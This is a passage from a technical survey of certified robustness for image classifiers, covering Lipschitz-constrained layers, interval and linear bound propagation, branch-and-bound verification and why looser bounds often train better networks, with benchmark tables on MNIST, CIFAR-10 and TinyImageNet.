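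$$\|\Delta x\|^2 - 2\sqrt2\, \Delta z^\top \Psi B\, \Delta x + 2 \|B^\top \Psi \Delta z\|^2 = \big\| \Delta x - \sqrt2\, B^\top \Psi \Delta z \big\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The ramp is an example of such a layer, with $\Psi = I$.

It remains to produce $A$ and $B$. The *Cayley transform* builds them from two unrestricted matrices $X$ and $Y$:

$$Z = X - X^\top + Y^\top Y, \qquad A^\top = (I + Z)^{-1}(I - Z), \qquad B^\top = -2Y (I + Z)^{-1}.$$

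The inverse always exists, and multiplying out gives $AA^\top + BB^\top = I$. For convolutional layers, a Fourier transform splits the large inverse into many small ones.

A chain of 1-Lipschitz layers is 1-Lipschitz, and scaling its input and output gives any other limit. The outgoing matrix of each sandwich layer and the incoming matrix of the next multiply to a single weight matrix, so the result is an ordinary feedforward network. Wang and Manchester also prove the converse, that every network satisfying the LipSDP constraint has this form.

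They measured the benefit by training networks with eight hidden layers to fit a square wave, then searching for the steepest slope in each. With $L$ limited to 1, the steepest slope found in the sandwich network was 99.9% of this limit, compared with 74% for a network of orthogonal layers, whose weight matrices preserve length. The product of the sandwich network's spectral norms was 65.9, so the product bound would have been about 66 times too large.

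Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use the same slope condition for a residual layer, which adds a correction to its own input:

$$h(x) = x - 2 W T^{-1} \sigma(W^\top x + b), \qquad T \text{ diagonal}, \quad T \succeq W^\top W.$$

With $\Delta v = W^\top \Delta x$, the condition on $T$ gives

$$\|\Delta h\|^2 \le \|\Delta x\|^2 - 4\, \Delta z^\top T^{-1} (\Delta v - \Delta z) \le \|\Delta x\|^2 .$$

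The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) sets $T_{ii} = \sum_j |W^\top W|_{ij}\, q_j / q_i$, where the $q_i$ are trainable positive numbers. After rescaling by the $q_i$, each diagonal entry of $T - W^\top W$ is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, so the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The only matrix inverted is the diagonal matrix $T$, which just requires dividing by its diagonal entries.

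The same condition explains some earlier designs. For example, in the *almost-orthogonal layer* (AOL) of Prach and Lampert, all the $q_i$ are equal and $T$ rescales a purely linear map to $W T^{-1/2} x$.

### Certified accuracy

These layers made it practical to train much larger networks. The biggest SLL network for CIFAR-10 has 120 convolutional and 15 fully connected layers. The table gives the percentage of test images that are both classified correctly and certified. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and Tiny ImageNet has 200.

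| Dataset | Network | Weights | No attack | $\epsilon = 36/255$ | $72/255$ | $108/255$ | $1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SLL, small | 41M | 71.5 | 62.8 | 53.7 | 45.2 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | SLL, extra large | 236M | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 | 20.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | AOL, large | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 | 23.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL, small | 41M | 45.8 | 34.8 | 26.5 | 20.2 | 7.2 |
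| CIFAR-100 | SLL, extra large | 236M | 47.8 | 36.7 | 28.3 | 22.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Sandwich | 26M | 46.3 | 35.3 | 26.3 | 20.3 | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | Sandwich | 39M | 33.4 | 24.7 | 18.1 | 13.4 | – |

The AOL figures date from 2022 and the others from 2023. On CIFAR-100, the sandwich network roughly matches the small SLL network while using fewer weights. On CIFAR-10, AOL is ahead of SLL at every perturbation size except the smallest. Making the SLL network almost six times as large adds only about two percentage points.

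The SLL rows come from a correction that Araujo and colleagues published in October 2023. Their original code added $10^{-6}$ to $q_i$ in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. That can make $T$ too small, so the layers were not provably 1-Lipschitz. Hu and colleagues found the mistake.

When Araujo and colleagues trained networks with the old formula but evaluated them with the correct one, the small network's results hardly changed. The extra-large network's certified accuracy at $\epsilon = 1$ fell from 27.3% to 21.5%, so most of the apparent benefit of size at that radius came from the error. Training seems to have exploited the gap between the code and the proof in the larger networks, much as adversarial training can exploit a weak attack.

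On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the networks also scale each class's weight vector in the last layer to length one. The whole network's Lipschitz constant can then exceed 1, so the $\sqrt2$ rule doesn't apply directly. A valid certificate can replace $\sqrt2$ with the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors.

Training time depends on the network's design. One pass over CIFAR-10 took 20 seconds for the small SLL network and 105 seconds for the extra-large one, which therefore needs about 29 hours for the full 1,000 passes. On CIFAR-100, a sandwich network with 12 million weights took 23 seconds per pass, compared with 121 seconds for an SLL network with 118 million. With $L$ limited to 2, this sandwich network was also more accurate than the SLL network under attack at $\epsilon = 36/255$ (47.1% compared with 44.0%), though these accuracies are not certified.

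### One constant for every input

Certification is fast with a global Lipschitz constant. The extra-large SLL network processed the whole Tiny ImageNet validation set in 8 seconds on four GPUs. A method that computes a separate Lipschitz bound around each image took 41 minutes.

Limiting the Lipschitz constant has the same drawback as the gradient SDP bound, because the certificate uses the same bound wherever the image lies. For the small SLL network on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack (a combination of several strong attacks) left 68.1% of images correctly classified at $\epsilon = 36/255$, about five percentage points above the certified accuracy. At $\epsilon = 1$ the gap was about 15 points. Some of the uncertified images that withstood AutoAttack may be vulnerable to better attacks, but a certificate that adapts to the image might cover others.

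Training for a Euclidean ball also makes it harder to certify the box used in most of the earlier experiments. To include the corners of a box of half-width $\epsilon$, the certificate has to cover a ball of radius $\sqrt d\, \epsilon$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. For MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.1$, the radius is 2.8. Within that ball, an attacker can turn seven black pixels white, which the box forbids. A network that is robust over the box may still fail certification because of such changes.

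On CIFAR-10 the factor is about 55, so the column for $108/255$ covers a box of half-width about $1.95/255$. The extra-large SLL network's certified accuracy in that column is 47.1%, close to the 47.8% that Dathathri and colleagues verified at $2/255$ with the activation SDP bound, but their network had only about 200,000 weights, less than a thousandth as many. Covering a box of half-width $8/255$ would require a ball of radius 1.74, and certified accuracy is already down to about 20% at a radius of 1.

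LipSDP doesn't require this conversion. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* mentions a 2022 extension of LipSDP that measures input changes by their largest entry, as the box does. But the sandwich and SLL layers satisfy only the Euclidean inequality.

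## Certified training with interval and linear bounds

Most certified training against the box attack uses interval or linear bounds. These bounds are usually looser than semidefinite bounds on an arbitrary network, but they take much less computation and work on deep convolutional networks.

### A linear bound from one backward pass

Wong and Kolter bound the worst-case margin without running a linear programming solver. Take a network with one hidden layer, with first-layer weights $W$ and biases $b$, and let $v$ again hold the weights to the wrong class minus the weights to the true class. Suppose the input $\hat z_j$ of each hidden unit lies between known limits $l_j$ and $u_j$. The graph of an unstable ReLU lies below the upper line of its triangle and above any line $\alpha_j \hat z_j$ with $0 \le \alpha_j \le 1$. Replacing each unit with its upper line if $v_j$ is positive and its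 lower line if $v_j$ is negative gives an upper bound on the wrong class's lead. This bound is a linear function of the pixels, and its maximum over the box has a simple formula.

Wong and Kolter give the lower line the same slope as the upper one, $\alpha_j = u_j/(u_j - l_j)$. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with this slope for each unstable unit, 1 for each unit that is always on and 0 for each unit that is always off. Leaving out the biases of the output layer, the bound is

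$$f(\tilde x) \;\le\; v^\top D(Wx + b) + \epsilon\,\|W^\top D v\|_1 + \sum_{j \text{ unstable}} \max(v_j, 0)\, \frac{u_j |l_j|}{u_j - l_j}.$$

Backpropagation computes the same product $W^\top D v$, except that its $D$ contains only zeros and ones. In a deeper network the backward pass continues through the earlier layers, and each hidden layer adds its own sum of corrections. The pass produces a feasible point of the linear program's dual, so by weak duality the bound holds for any choice of the slopes $\alpha_j$.

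In the toy problem with $z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, both slopes are $\tfrac12$ at the origin. The vector $W^\top D v$ is $(1, 0)$, which contributes $\epsilon$, and each unit adds a correction of $\epsilon$. The total is $3\epsilon$, which matches the full linear program. The fixed slope can loosen the bound when a weight is negative. For $f(x) = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ with $x_1$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the true maximum is 0. A lower line of slope 0 gives this value, but a line of slope $\tfrac12$ gives $\epsilon/2$.

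To train on the bound, Wong and Kolter compute it for every wrong class and use the results in the loss in place of the scores, with 0 for the true class. Cross-entropy rises with each wrong class's score and does not change when all scores shift equally, so the loss at these bounds is at least as high as the loss at any point in the box. Every step is differentiable, including computing the limits $l_j$ and $u_j$, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce the bound.

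The bound is also useful on new, unlabeled images. If it does not certify the network's prediction, the user can flag the image as possibly altered. This check always flags a correctly classified image that an attacker has changed by at most $\epsilon$ to get a different prediction. The box around the altered image contains the original, which the network classifies differently, so no certificate can exist. The check also flags some unaltered images.

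### Limits for the hidden layers

The backward pass takes little time once the limits $l_j$ and $u_j$ are known. Interval arithmetic gives them exactly for the first hidden layer. For each later layer, Wong and Kolter apply the linear bound again, this time to each unit of that layer instead of to the wrong class's lead. They compute this with forward passes, one for each input pixel and one for each unstable unit in an earlier layer, so an MNIST image needs at least 784 passes.

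Their MNIST network has 4,804 ReLUs, and training it for 100 epochs took about five hours on one GPU, which they estimate is two to three orders of magnitude longer than ordinary training. The certified error was 5.82% and the exact value was 4.38%, so the bound was fairly tight on this network. Clean error was 1.80%, compared with 1.07% under ordinary training. The increase was larger on Fashion-MNIST, from 9.36% to 21.73%.

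Wong and Kolter suggested random projections to handle larger inputs, and *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) develops the idea. The slow part of computing each limit is a norm $\|g\|_1$, where $g$ has one entry per pixel. Let $r$ be a vector of independent random numbers from the standard Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. Then $r^\top g$ also has a Cauchy distribution, and the median of its absolute value is $\|g\|_1$. The median of $|r^\top g|$ over 50 random vectors, for example, estimates the norm with 50 passes instead of 784, and the number of passes no longer depends on the image size. The estimate can fall below the true norm, so it isn't a strict bound, and a proof for the finished network requires the exact computation.

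### Training on intervals

Interval bound propagation, which Gowal and colleagues developed into a training method in 2018, needs no extra passes for the hidden limits. It carries a centre $\mu$ and a radius $r$ for every unit, starting with the image itself and a radius of $\epsilon$ for every pixel. As in the introduction, a layer of weights gives the limits $l$ and $u = W\mu + b \mp |W|\,r$, and a ReLU then gives the new centre and radius:

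$$\mu' = \tfrac12\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(u) + \mathrm{ReLU}(l)\big), \qquad r' = \tfrac12\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(l)\big).$$

De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, merge the last layer with the subtraction of the true class's score, so that the interval applies to the lead. If $w$ is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, the lead is at most $w^\top \mu + |w|^\top r$ plus the difference of their biases. Separate intervals for the two scores would give a looser bound. For example, if the true class's score is $h$, the wrong class's score is $h - 1$ and $h$ lies between 0 and 2, the two intervals overlap even though the wrong class always trails by 1. The bounds on the leads then enter the cross-entropy loss as in Wong and Kolter's method.

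At the start of training, the intervals are far too wide to be useful. With the usual random weights of variance $2/n$, a layer with $n = 500$ inputs multiplies the radius by about 25, and a ReLU then halves the radius of any interval centred on zero. The radius therefore grows about thirteenfold per layer, and the initial loss of a seven-layer network is very large. Developers therefore train on unaltered images first, then raise $\epsilon$ gradually from zero. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, training for CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 2/255$ takes 160 epochs, and $\epsilon$ grows during the first 80. The benchmark also uses an initialisation that Shi and colleagues proposed in 2021, which scales the weights so that the intervals keep roughly the same width from layer to layer.

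The final training box may be larger than the test box. For MNIST networks tested at $\epsilon = 0.1$, Mao and colleagues always trained with $\epsilon = 0.2$.

### CROWN-IBP

CROWN-IBP, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines interval and linear bounds. As Mao and colleagues describe it, the method uses interval arithmetic to bound all hidden units, then uses those limits to compute a linear bound backwards from the output. This avoids the passes for individual pixels and unstable units, which take the most computation in Wong and Kolter's method.

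With one hidden layer, the interval limits are exact, so the combination loses nothing. The difference appears with a second hidden layer. Add to the toy problem a unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 3\epsilon)$, whose output is always zero because $z_1 + z_2$ never exceeds $2\epsilon$. The bounds on its output at the origin are as follows:

- Wong and Kolter's method uses the linear bound $z_1 + z_2 \le 3\epsilon$ to show that the unit is always off, which gives the exact answer, 0.
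- Interval arithmetic allows $z_1 + z_2$ to reach $4\epsilon$, so the bound is $\epsilon$.
- CROWN-IBP starts from the interval limits $-3\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ on the unit's input. The upper line of its triangle is then $\tfrac14(z_1 + z_2)$, and the backward pass bounds this by $0.75\epsilon$.

Computing a separate linear bound for every wrong class would be slow on a dataset with 200 classes. A later version of CROWN-IBP bounds the loss directly, so the number of linear bounds no longer grows with the number of classes. Mao and colleagues use this version.

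They measure the computation each method needs in ordinary training steps. A step consists of a forward pass and a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation, so a step is equivalent to about three forward passes. In the table, $M$ is the number of attack steps per image, counting restarts.

| Training method | Cost in ordinary steps | Approximate cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
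| Ordinary | 1 | 3 |
| Wong and Kolter's linear bound, on MNIST | 100 to 1,000 | 300 to 3,000 |
| IBP | 2 | 6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 4 | 12 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | $M + 1$ | $3M + 3$ |
| SABR or MTL-IBP | $M + 2$ | $3M + 6$ |

Strict interval training takes less computation than adversarial training with more than one attack step. Mao and colleagues trained a network with over 10 million weights on MNIST in about 35 minutes with IBP and about four hours with PGD.

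### Losses that give up the strict bound

Training on interval bounds over the whole box constrains the weights heavily and lowers clean accuracy. Later methods constrain them less by training on a value between the loss that an attack finds and the interval bound. This value can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so it does not certify the network, and a separate verifier has to do that after training.

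*SABR* computes interval bounds over a small box. It runs a PGD attack on the image and places a box of radius $\lambda\epsilon$ around the point the attack finds, moving the centre inwards if necessary to keep the small box inside the full one. In the toy problem at the origin, an attack can find the point $(\epsilon, 0)$, where $z_1 + z_2$ reaches its maximum of $2\epsilon$. The small box is then centred at $((1-\lambda)\epsilon, 0)$, and interval arithmetic gives $2(1 + \lambda)\epsilon$. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, this value rises from the true maximum to the ordinary interval bound of $4\epsilon$.

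De Palma, Bunel and colleagues call a loss *expressive* if a parameter can move it continuously from the attack loss to the interval loss in this way. They proposed three simple ones in 2024. *MTL-IBP* averages the two losses,

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}},$$

*CC-IBP* averages the leads before computing the loss, and *Exp-IBP* uses the product $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}^{1-\alpha}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}^{\alpha}$. In the toy problem, CC-IBP's averaged lead is $2(1+\alpha)\epsilon$, the same as SABR's if $\lambda = \alpha$. If the attack stops too early, at $(0, \epsilon)$, where $z_1 + z_2 = \epsilon$, the averaged lead for $\alpha = 0.01$ is $1.03\epsilon$, about half the true maximum.

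The best settings depend strongly on the size of the perturbation box. For CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, Mao and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.01$ for MTL-IBP and a small-box radius of $0.3/255$ for SABR. At $8/255$, they chose $\alpha = 0.5$ and a radius of $5.6/255$. They found that weakening the interval term improves both clean and certified accuracy at first, but beyond a certain point certified accuracy falls sharply while clean accuracy keeps rising.

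A 1% weight on the interval loss can still matter because that loss may be huge. De Palma and colleagues measured interval losses of roughly $10^5$ to $10^6$ on adversarially trained 18-layer residual networks. With an attack loss of 1, an interval loss of $10^6$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, MTL-IBP gives about 10,000 and Exp-IBP gives 1.15. This difference affected training on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$. With a short training schedule, they could not tune MTL-IBP to give an 18-layer residual network more than negligible certified accuracy under interval bounds, while Exp-IBP reached almost 20%. The two losses perform about equally well on the shallower networks common in certified training.

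### Certification by branch and bound

The verifier for these networks combines linear bounds with splitting. It picks an unstable ReLU and considers separately the cases where the unit is on and off. The unit is exactly linear in each case, so the bound becomes tighter. The network is robust if the bound is below zero in both cases, and the verifier splits again any case where the bound is not below zero. In the toy problem, splitting both units leaves four cases. The sum $z_1 + z_2$ is at most $2\epsilon$ in each of them, so the bound is now exact.

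The number of cases can double with each unstable unit, so this works only if training leaves few unstable units. In Mao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks for $2/255$, interval bounds show that on average at most 1.3% of the ReLUs are unstable after IBP training and at most 3.4% after MTL-IBP training. The figure for the SDP-trained MNIST network was about 75%.

The table below shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each of three verifiers certified at $2/255$. Mao and colleagues gave MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, up to 1,000 seconds per image. The last column shows accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound on the percentage that any verifier could certify.

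| Training | Intervals | CROWN-IBP | MN-BaB | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.2 | 54.6 | 56.0 | 56.1 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.9 | 54.9 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| SABR | 12.1 | 44.8 | 63.6 | 65.6 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.6 | 23.3 | 64.4 | 67.7 |

The interval bound that helped train the MTL-IBP network certifies almost none of its images, but branch and bound leaves only about 3% of them undecided. With IBP training, all three verifiers certify nearly the same share of images, so the slow verifier is hardly necessary.

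The higher accuracy requires more computing time. Certifying the MTL-IBP network on all 10,000 images took about three days on one GPU, or 27 seconds per image on average. This is too slow for a system that must decide in real time whether to trust a prediction. An interval certificate takes about as long as two ordinary predictions.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks have better clean accuracy than certified ones and withstand more attacks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* uses adversarially trained networks to guide certified training through *distillation*, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher has the same architecture as the student and is trained only with PGD. The student minimises the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for differing from the teacher in the last hidden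 layer.

Let $t_j$ be the teacher's activation for hidden unit $j$ on the unaltered image. For the student, let $h_j$ be the activation at the attacked image and let $l_j$ and $u_j$ be the interval limits on that activation over the box. The penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_j \max\Big\{ \big((1-\alpha) h_j + \alpha l_j - t_j\big)^2,\; \big((1-\alpha) h_j + \alpha u_j - t_j\big)^2 \Big\},$$

with the same $\alpha$ as in the CC-IBP loss. With $\alpha = 0$, the sum is the squared distance between the student's activations under attack and the teacher's clean ones. With $\alpha = 1$, it is an upper bound on that distance over the whole box.

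The resulting method, CC-Dist, improved on CC-IBP in most respects. At $2/255$ on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy over six runs rose from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At $8/255$, clean accuracy rose by about one percentage point, but the change in certified accuracy was within the uncertainty. The method also helped on a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and 64 × 64-pixel images, though certified accuracy there is still only 14.1% at $1/255$, with a clean accuracy of 28.6%.

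The verifier certified the teacher as robust on only 1.2% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at $2/255$, compared with 64.4% for the student. The teacher's robustness still matters. With a teacher given only ordinary training, the student's certified accuracy on the full test set fell to 62.5%, below that of CC-IBP without a teacher. A more accurate teacher doesn't always produce a better student. On TinyImageNet, an 18-layer residual teacher had better clean accuracy and withstood more attacks than the usual teacher, but its student had lower clean and certified accuracy than the usual teacher's student. The residual teacher was trained on a shorter schedule, so it's unclear from this comparison whether larger teachers can help.

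Training the teacher adds about 14% to training time on CIFAR-10 and about 65% on TinyImageNet. Verifying the student takes 50% to 75% longer than verifying a CC-IBP network.

### Certified accuracy on the standard benchmarks

Each cell in the next table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. The two rows marked history date from 2018 and describe much smaller networks. The rest use CNN7, a network with seven convolutional and linear layers and over 10 million weights. Mao and colleagues certified their networks with MN-BaB, while the CC-Dist figures come from OVAL, another branch-and-bound verifier, run for up to 600 seconds per image. TAPS is another hybrid method. It uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest.

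| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *History: gradient SDP bound, 500 hidden units* | 95.8 / 65 | – | – | – | – |
| *History: Wong and Kolter, 4,804 ReLUs* | 98.2 / 94.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Ordinary | 99.5 / – | 99.5 / – | 91.3 / – | 91.3 / – | 48.0 / – |
| IBP | 98.9 / 98.3 | 98.5 / 93.8 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
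| CROWN-IBP | 98.9 / 98.2 | 98.5 / 93.9 | 67.6 / 57.1 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 28.4 / 22.1 |
| SABR | 99.1 / 98.4 | 98.7 / 93.7 | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
| TAPS | 99.2 / 98.5 | 98.6 / 94.0 | 74.4 / 61.3 | 50.0 / 35.3 | 28.6 / 21.6 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.2 / 98.4 | 98.7 / 93.9 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| CC-Dist (2026) | – | – | 81.6 / 64.4 | 55.2 / 35.1 | 43.9 / 27.6 |

On MNIST, certified training now lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, it lowers clean accuracy by about 10 points at $2/255$ and 36 at $8/255$, even with the method that has the best clean accuracy. The newer losses help mainly with small boxes. At $2/255$, MTL-IBP improves on IBP by about 11 points in clean accuracy and 8 in certified accuracy. At $8/255$, it improves clean accuracy by about 6 points, but certified accuracy is almost the same.

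Small differences in the table mean little. Over three runs of MTL-IBP at $2/255$, certified accuracy averaged 64.0% with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the 64.4% in the table is one standard deviation above the mean. On MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.3$, earlier papers reported 93.10% for IBP and 93.62% for the best newer methods. After Mao and colleagues tuned all methods equally and corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, these figures rose to 93.80% and 93.95%. The newer methods' relative reduction in certified error over IBP shrank from 8% to 2.5%. Most of the improvement over the old IBP result therefore came from better training practice and can be achieved with IBP itself.

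The comparison between CC-Dist and MTL-IBP also needs care because the two rows come from different papers. The verifiers are unlikely to explain much of the difference, since MN-BaB and OVAL disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 images in a direct test at $2/255$. Tuning matters more. On TinyImageNet, CC-Dist's clean accuracy is almost 8 points higher, but the CC-Dist paper's own CC-IBP baseline, which has no teacher, already reaches 41.3%, with a certified accuracy of 26.5%. The teacher accounts for the last 2.6 points of the gap in clean accuracy. Researchers in this field also commonly tune on the same images they use for the final evaluation, so all the recent figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

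Mao and colleagues list a certified accuracy of about zero on every benchmark for adversarially trained CNN7 networks. They infer this from the first ten images, none of which MN-BaB could certify in time. That sample seems to have been misleading on TinyImageNet, because the adversarially trained teacher in the CC-Dist experiments has a certified accuracy of 17.4% on the first 500 images, and its student has 32.6%.

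The record at $8/255$ on CIFAR-10 belongs to SortNet, which is not in the table. Its output cannot change by more than the largest change in any input pixel. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* lists its certified accuracy as 40.4% and its clean accuracy as 54.8%. On smaller boxes, SortNet falls behind the newer ReLU networks. Its certified accuracy at $2/255$ is 56.9%, about the same as with IBP or CROWN-IBP training, and on TinyImageNet it is 18.2%, lower than any certified accuracy in the table's TinyImageNet column.

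Certification tends to fail on the same images across the ReLU networks. Mao and colleagues compared the networks from six certified training methods on MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.1$, and 93 of the 10,000 test images were not certified for any of the networks. The researchers would expect no such images if the failures were independent. They suggest that some images are intrinsically harder to certify, and that presenting images to the network in order of difficulty might improve training.

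## Does a tighter bound train a better network?

Most of the best certified ReLU networks are trained with interval arithmetic, even though it gives the loosest of the common bounds. One would expect a tighter bound to train a better network, because it overstates the worst-case loss by less and so should place fewer unnecessary constraints on the weights. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested this expectation on five bounds in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*.

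### Five bounds, trained and compared

Three of the five are IBP, CROWN and *DeepZ*, another name for Wong and Kolter's linear bound. CROWN uses the same upper line for an unstable ReLU as DeepZ, but its lower line has slope 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. The fourth, *hBox*, carries exact linear expressions through the weights and the stable ReLUs and uses an interval at each unstable one. The fifth is the CROWN-IBP bound, trained without the interval loss that developers usually mix in.

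To measure tightness, Jovanović and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network, computed the percentage of images each bound certifies at each of 100 box sizes from 0 to 0.07, and took the area under the curve. A bound that certified everything would score 7. They then trained new networks on each bound and certified them with the same bound, at $\epsilon = 0.3$ on MNIST and $8/255$ on CIFAR-10.

| Bound | Tightness | Certified, MNIST convolutional | Certified, MNIST fully connected | Certified, CIFAR-10 | Continuous in the weights | Sensitivity |
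|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 74.0% | 29.0% | Yes | Low |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 57.0% | 20.0% | No | Low |
| CROWN-IBP bound | 2.15 | 75.4% | 70.5% | 24.3% | No | High |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 64.2% | 22.8% | Yes | High |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | 57.3% | Out of memory | No | High |

Training with IBP, the loosest bound, produced the best network in five of six combinations of dataset and architecture. The exception was the fully connected Fashion-MNIST network, where CROWN-IBP certified 41.1% and IBP 40.4%. The other bounds did not always rank from loosest to tightest. On the fully connected MNIST network, hBox came last although it is the second loosest.

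All five differences are small compared with the effect of training on any bound at all. When Jovanović and colleagues trained the MNIST convolutional network adversarially instead, the best of the five certified 11.9% at $\epsilon = 0.3$.

The hBox result is the most informative about the cause. For any fixed network, hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies, so the best network for hBox is at least as good as the best one for IBP. If training with hBox does worse, gradient descent must have failed to find the better weights. This argument does not apply to CROWN, because CROWN is usually, but not always, tighter than IBP.

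### Jumps and local optima

Even a single ReLU can make CROWN's lower bound jump as a weight changes. Let $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) + 1$ with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ and one trainable weight $w$. The true minimum is 1 for every $w \le 1$, and IBP gives this value exactly. CROWN also gives 1 when $w \le 0$, because it uses a lower line of slope 0. When $w > 0$, it uses slope 1, and the lower bound becomes $w$. The bound drops from 1 to 0 as $w$ increases past zero, and the gradient on either side does not reflect this drop.

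hBox jumps when a unit becomes stable, because it then switches from an interval to the exact expression. Subtract two copies of the same unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)$, and the result is always zero, but the hBox lower bound approaches $-2$ as $w$ rises towards 1 and then leaps to 0. Jovanović and colleagues prove that IBP and DeepZ never jump.

DeepZ has a different problem, called *sensitivity*. If the first-layer weights shift by a distance $\delta$ in a fixed direction, the bound becomes a function of $\delta$. Under IBP this function is piecewise linear. Under DeepZ and CROWN each triangle's slope, $u/(u-l)$, depends on $\delta$, so the bound is a ratio of polynomials. With $M$ units in every layer, the degree can reach $2M$ for one hidden layer and $6M^2$ for two, which is 60,000 when $M = 100$. Such a function can have many local optima where gradient descent gets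 stuck. However, these degrees are upper limits and do not show how many local optima a real network has.

Comparing five bounds cannot isolate a cause, because the bounds differ in several ways at once. Jovanović and colleagues came closer by deliberately loosening IBP in two ways. One version widens every interval by a fixed amount $\omega$ on both sides before each ReLU. The other widens it by an amount between 0 and $\omega$ that jumps as the weights change, which makes the bound tighter than the first but discontinuous. With $\omega = 1$ on the MNIST convolutional network, the continuous version certified 80.0%, while the discontinuous version certified 81.8% with few jumps and 57.0% with very many. With $\omega = 2$, the figures were 73.4%, 78.3% and 11.3%, in the same order, and the last is no better than always guessing the same digit. At $\omega = 0.01$ the versions hardly differed.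 Frequent, large jumps clearly do harm, but a modest number can be worth accepting for a tighter bound.

They also tried to repair the existing relaxations, for example by fixing CROWN's lower line so that it never switches. Each repair tended to damage another property, and none of the repaired bounds outperformed IBP.

Later papers have adopted this explanation. For example, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* attributes the success of the loosest bounds to their relative smoothness and continuity. But a continuous bound can still be hard to train with. De Palma and colleagues could not apply pure IBP directly to an 18-layer residual network in their setting, partly because the interval loss explodes at initialisation.

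None of these experiments used a semidefinite bound. Jovanović and colleagues considered only linear relaxations, because these scale to larger networks than SDPs do, and they tested only large boxes. The paradox is therefore a finding about a few linear relaxations under strong attacks, and SDPs have to be examined separately.

### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima are to blame, removing them should let the tighter bounds win. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) replace the loss at the current weights $\theta$ by its average over random weights nearby:

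$$\mathcal{L}_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta + \eta)\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Averaging provably makes the loss infinitely differentiable, provided the original loss does not grow too fast, and makes its local optima less sharp.

Take the CROWN bound from the example as a loss to be minimised. Its lowest values lie just above $w = 0$. Ordinary descent approaches them from the right, steps over the edge and lands on the flat part at height 1, where the gradient is zero. The smoothed loss has the derivative

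$$\Phi(w/\sigma) - \tfrac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi(w/\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The second term comes from the jump. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $w = -0.1$ the derivative is about $-2.3$, so descent now moves $w$ back up towards the low values.

Calculating the average exactly takes too much computation, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient in two ways. *PGPE* evaluates the loss at pairs of opposite random perturbations and combines the differences. It needs no backpropagation, but 256 evaluations cover only 128 directions, and even their small MNIST network has 5,200 weights. *Randomized gradient smoothing* (RGS) averages the ordinary gradients at two perturbed points. It only doubles the computation, but it can miss jumps in the loss entirely. In the example, it keeps the term $\Phi(w/\sigma)$ and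 loses the other, so at $w = -0.1$ it moves $w$ the wrong way.

The next table gives certified accuracy for a network with three layers. "Smoothed" means PGPE, and a branch-and-bound verifier certified every network.

| Dataset and box | IBP | CROWN | IBP, smoothed | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
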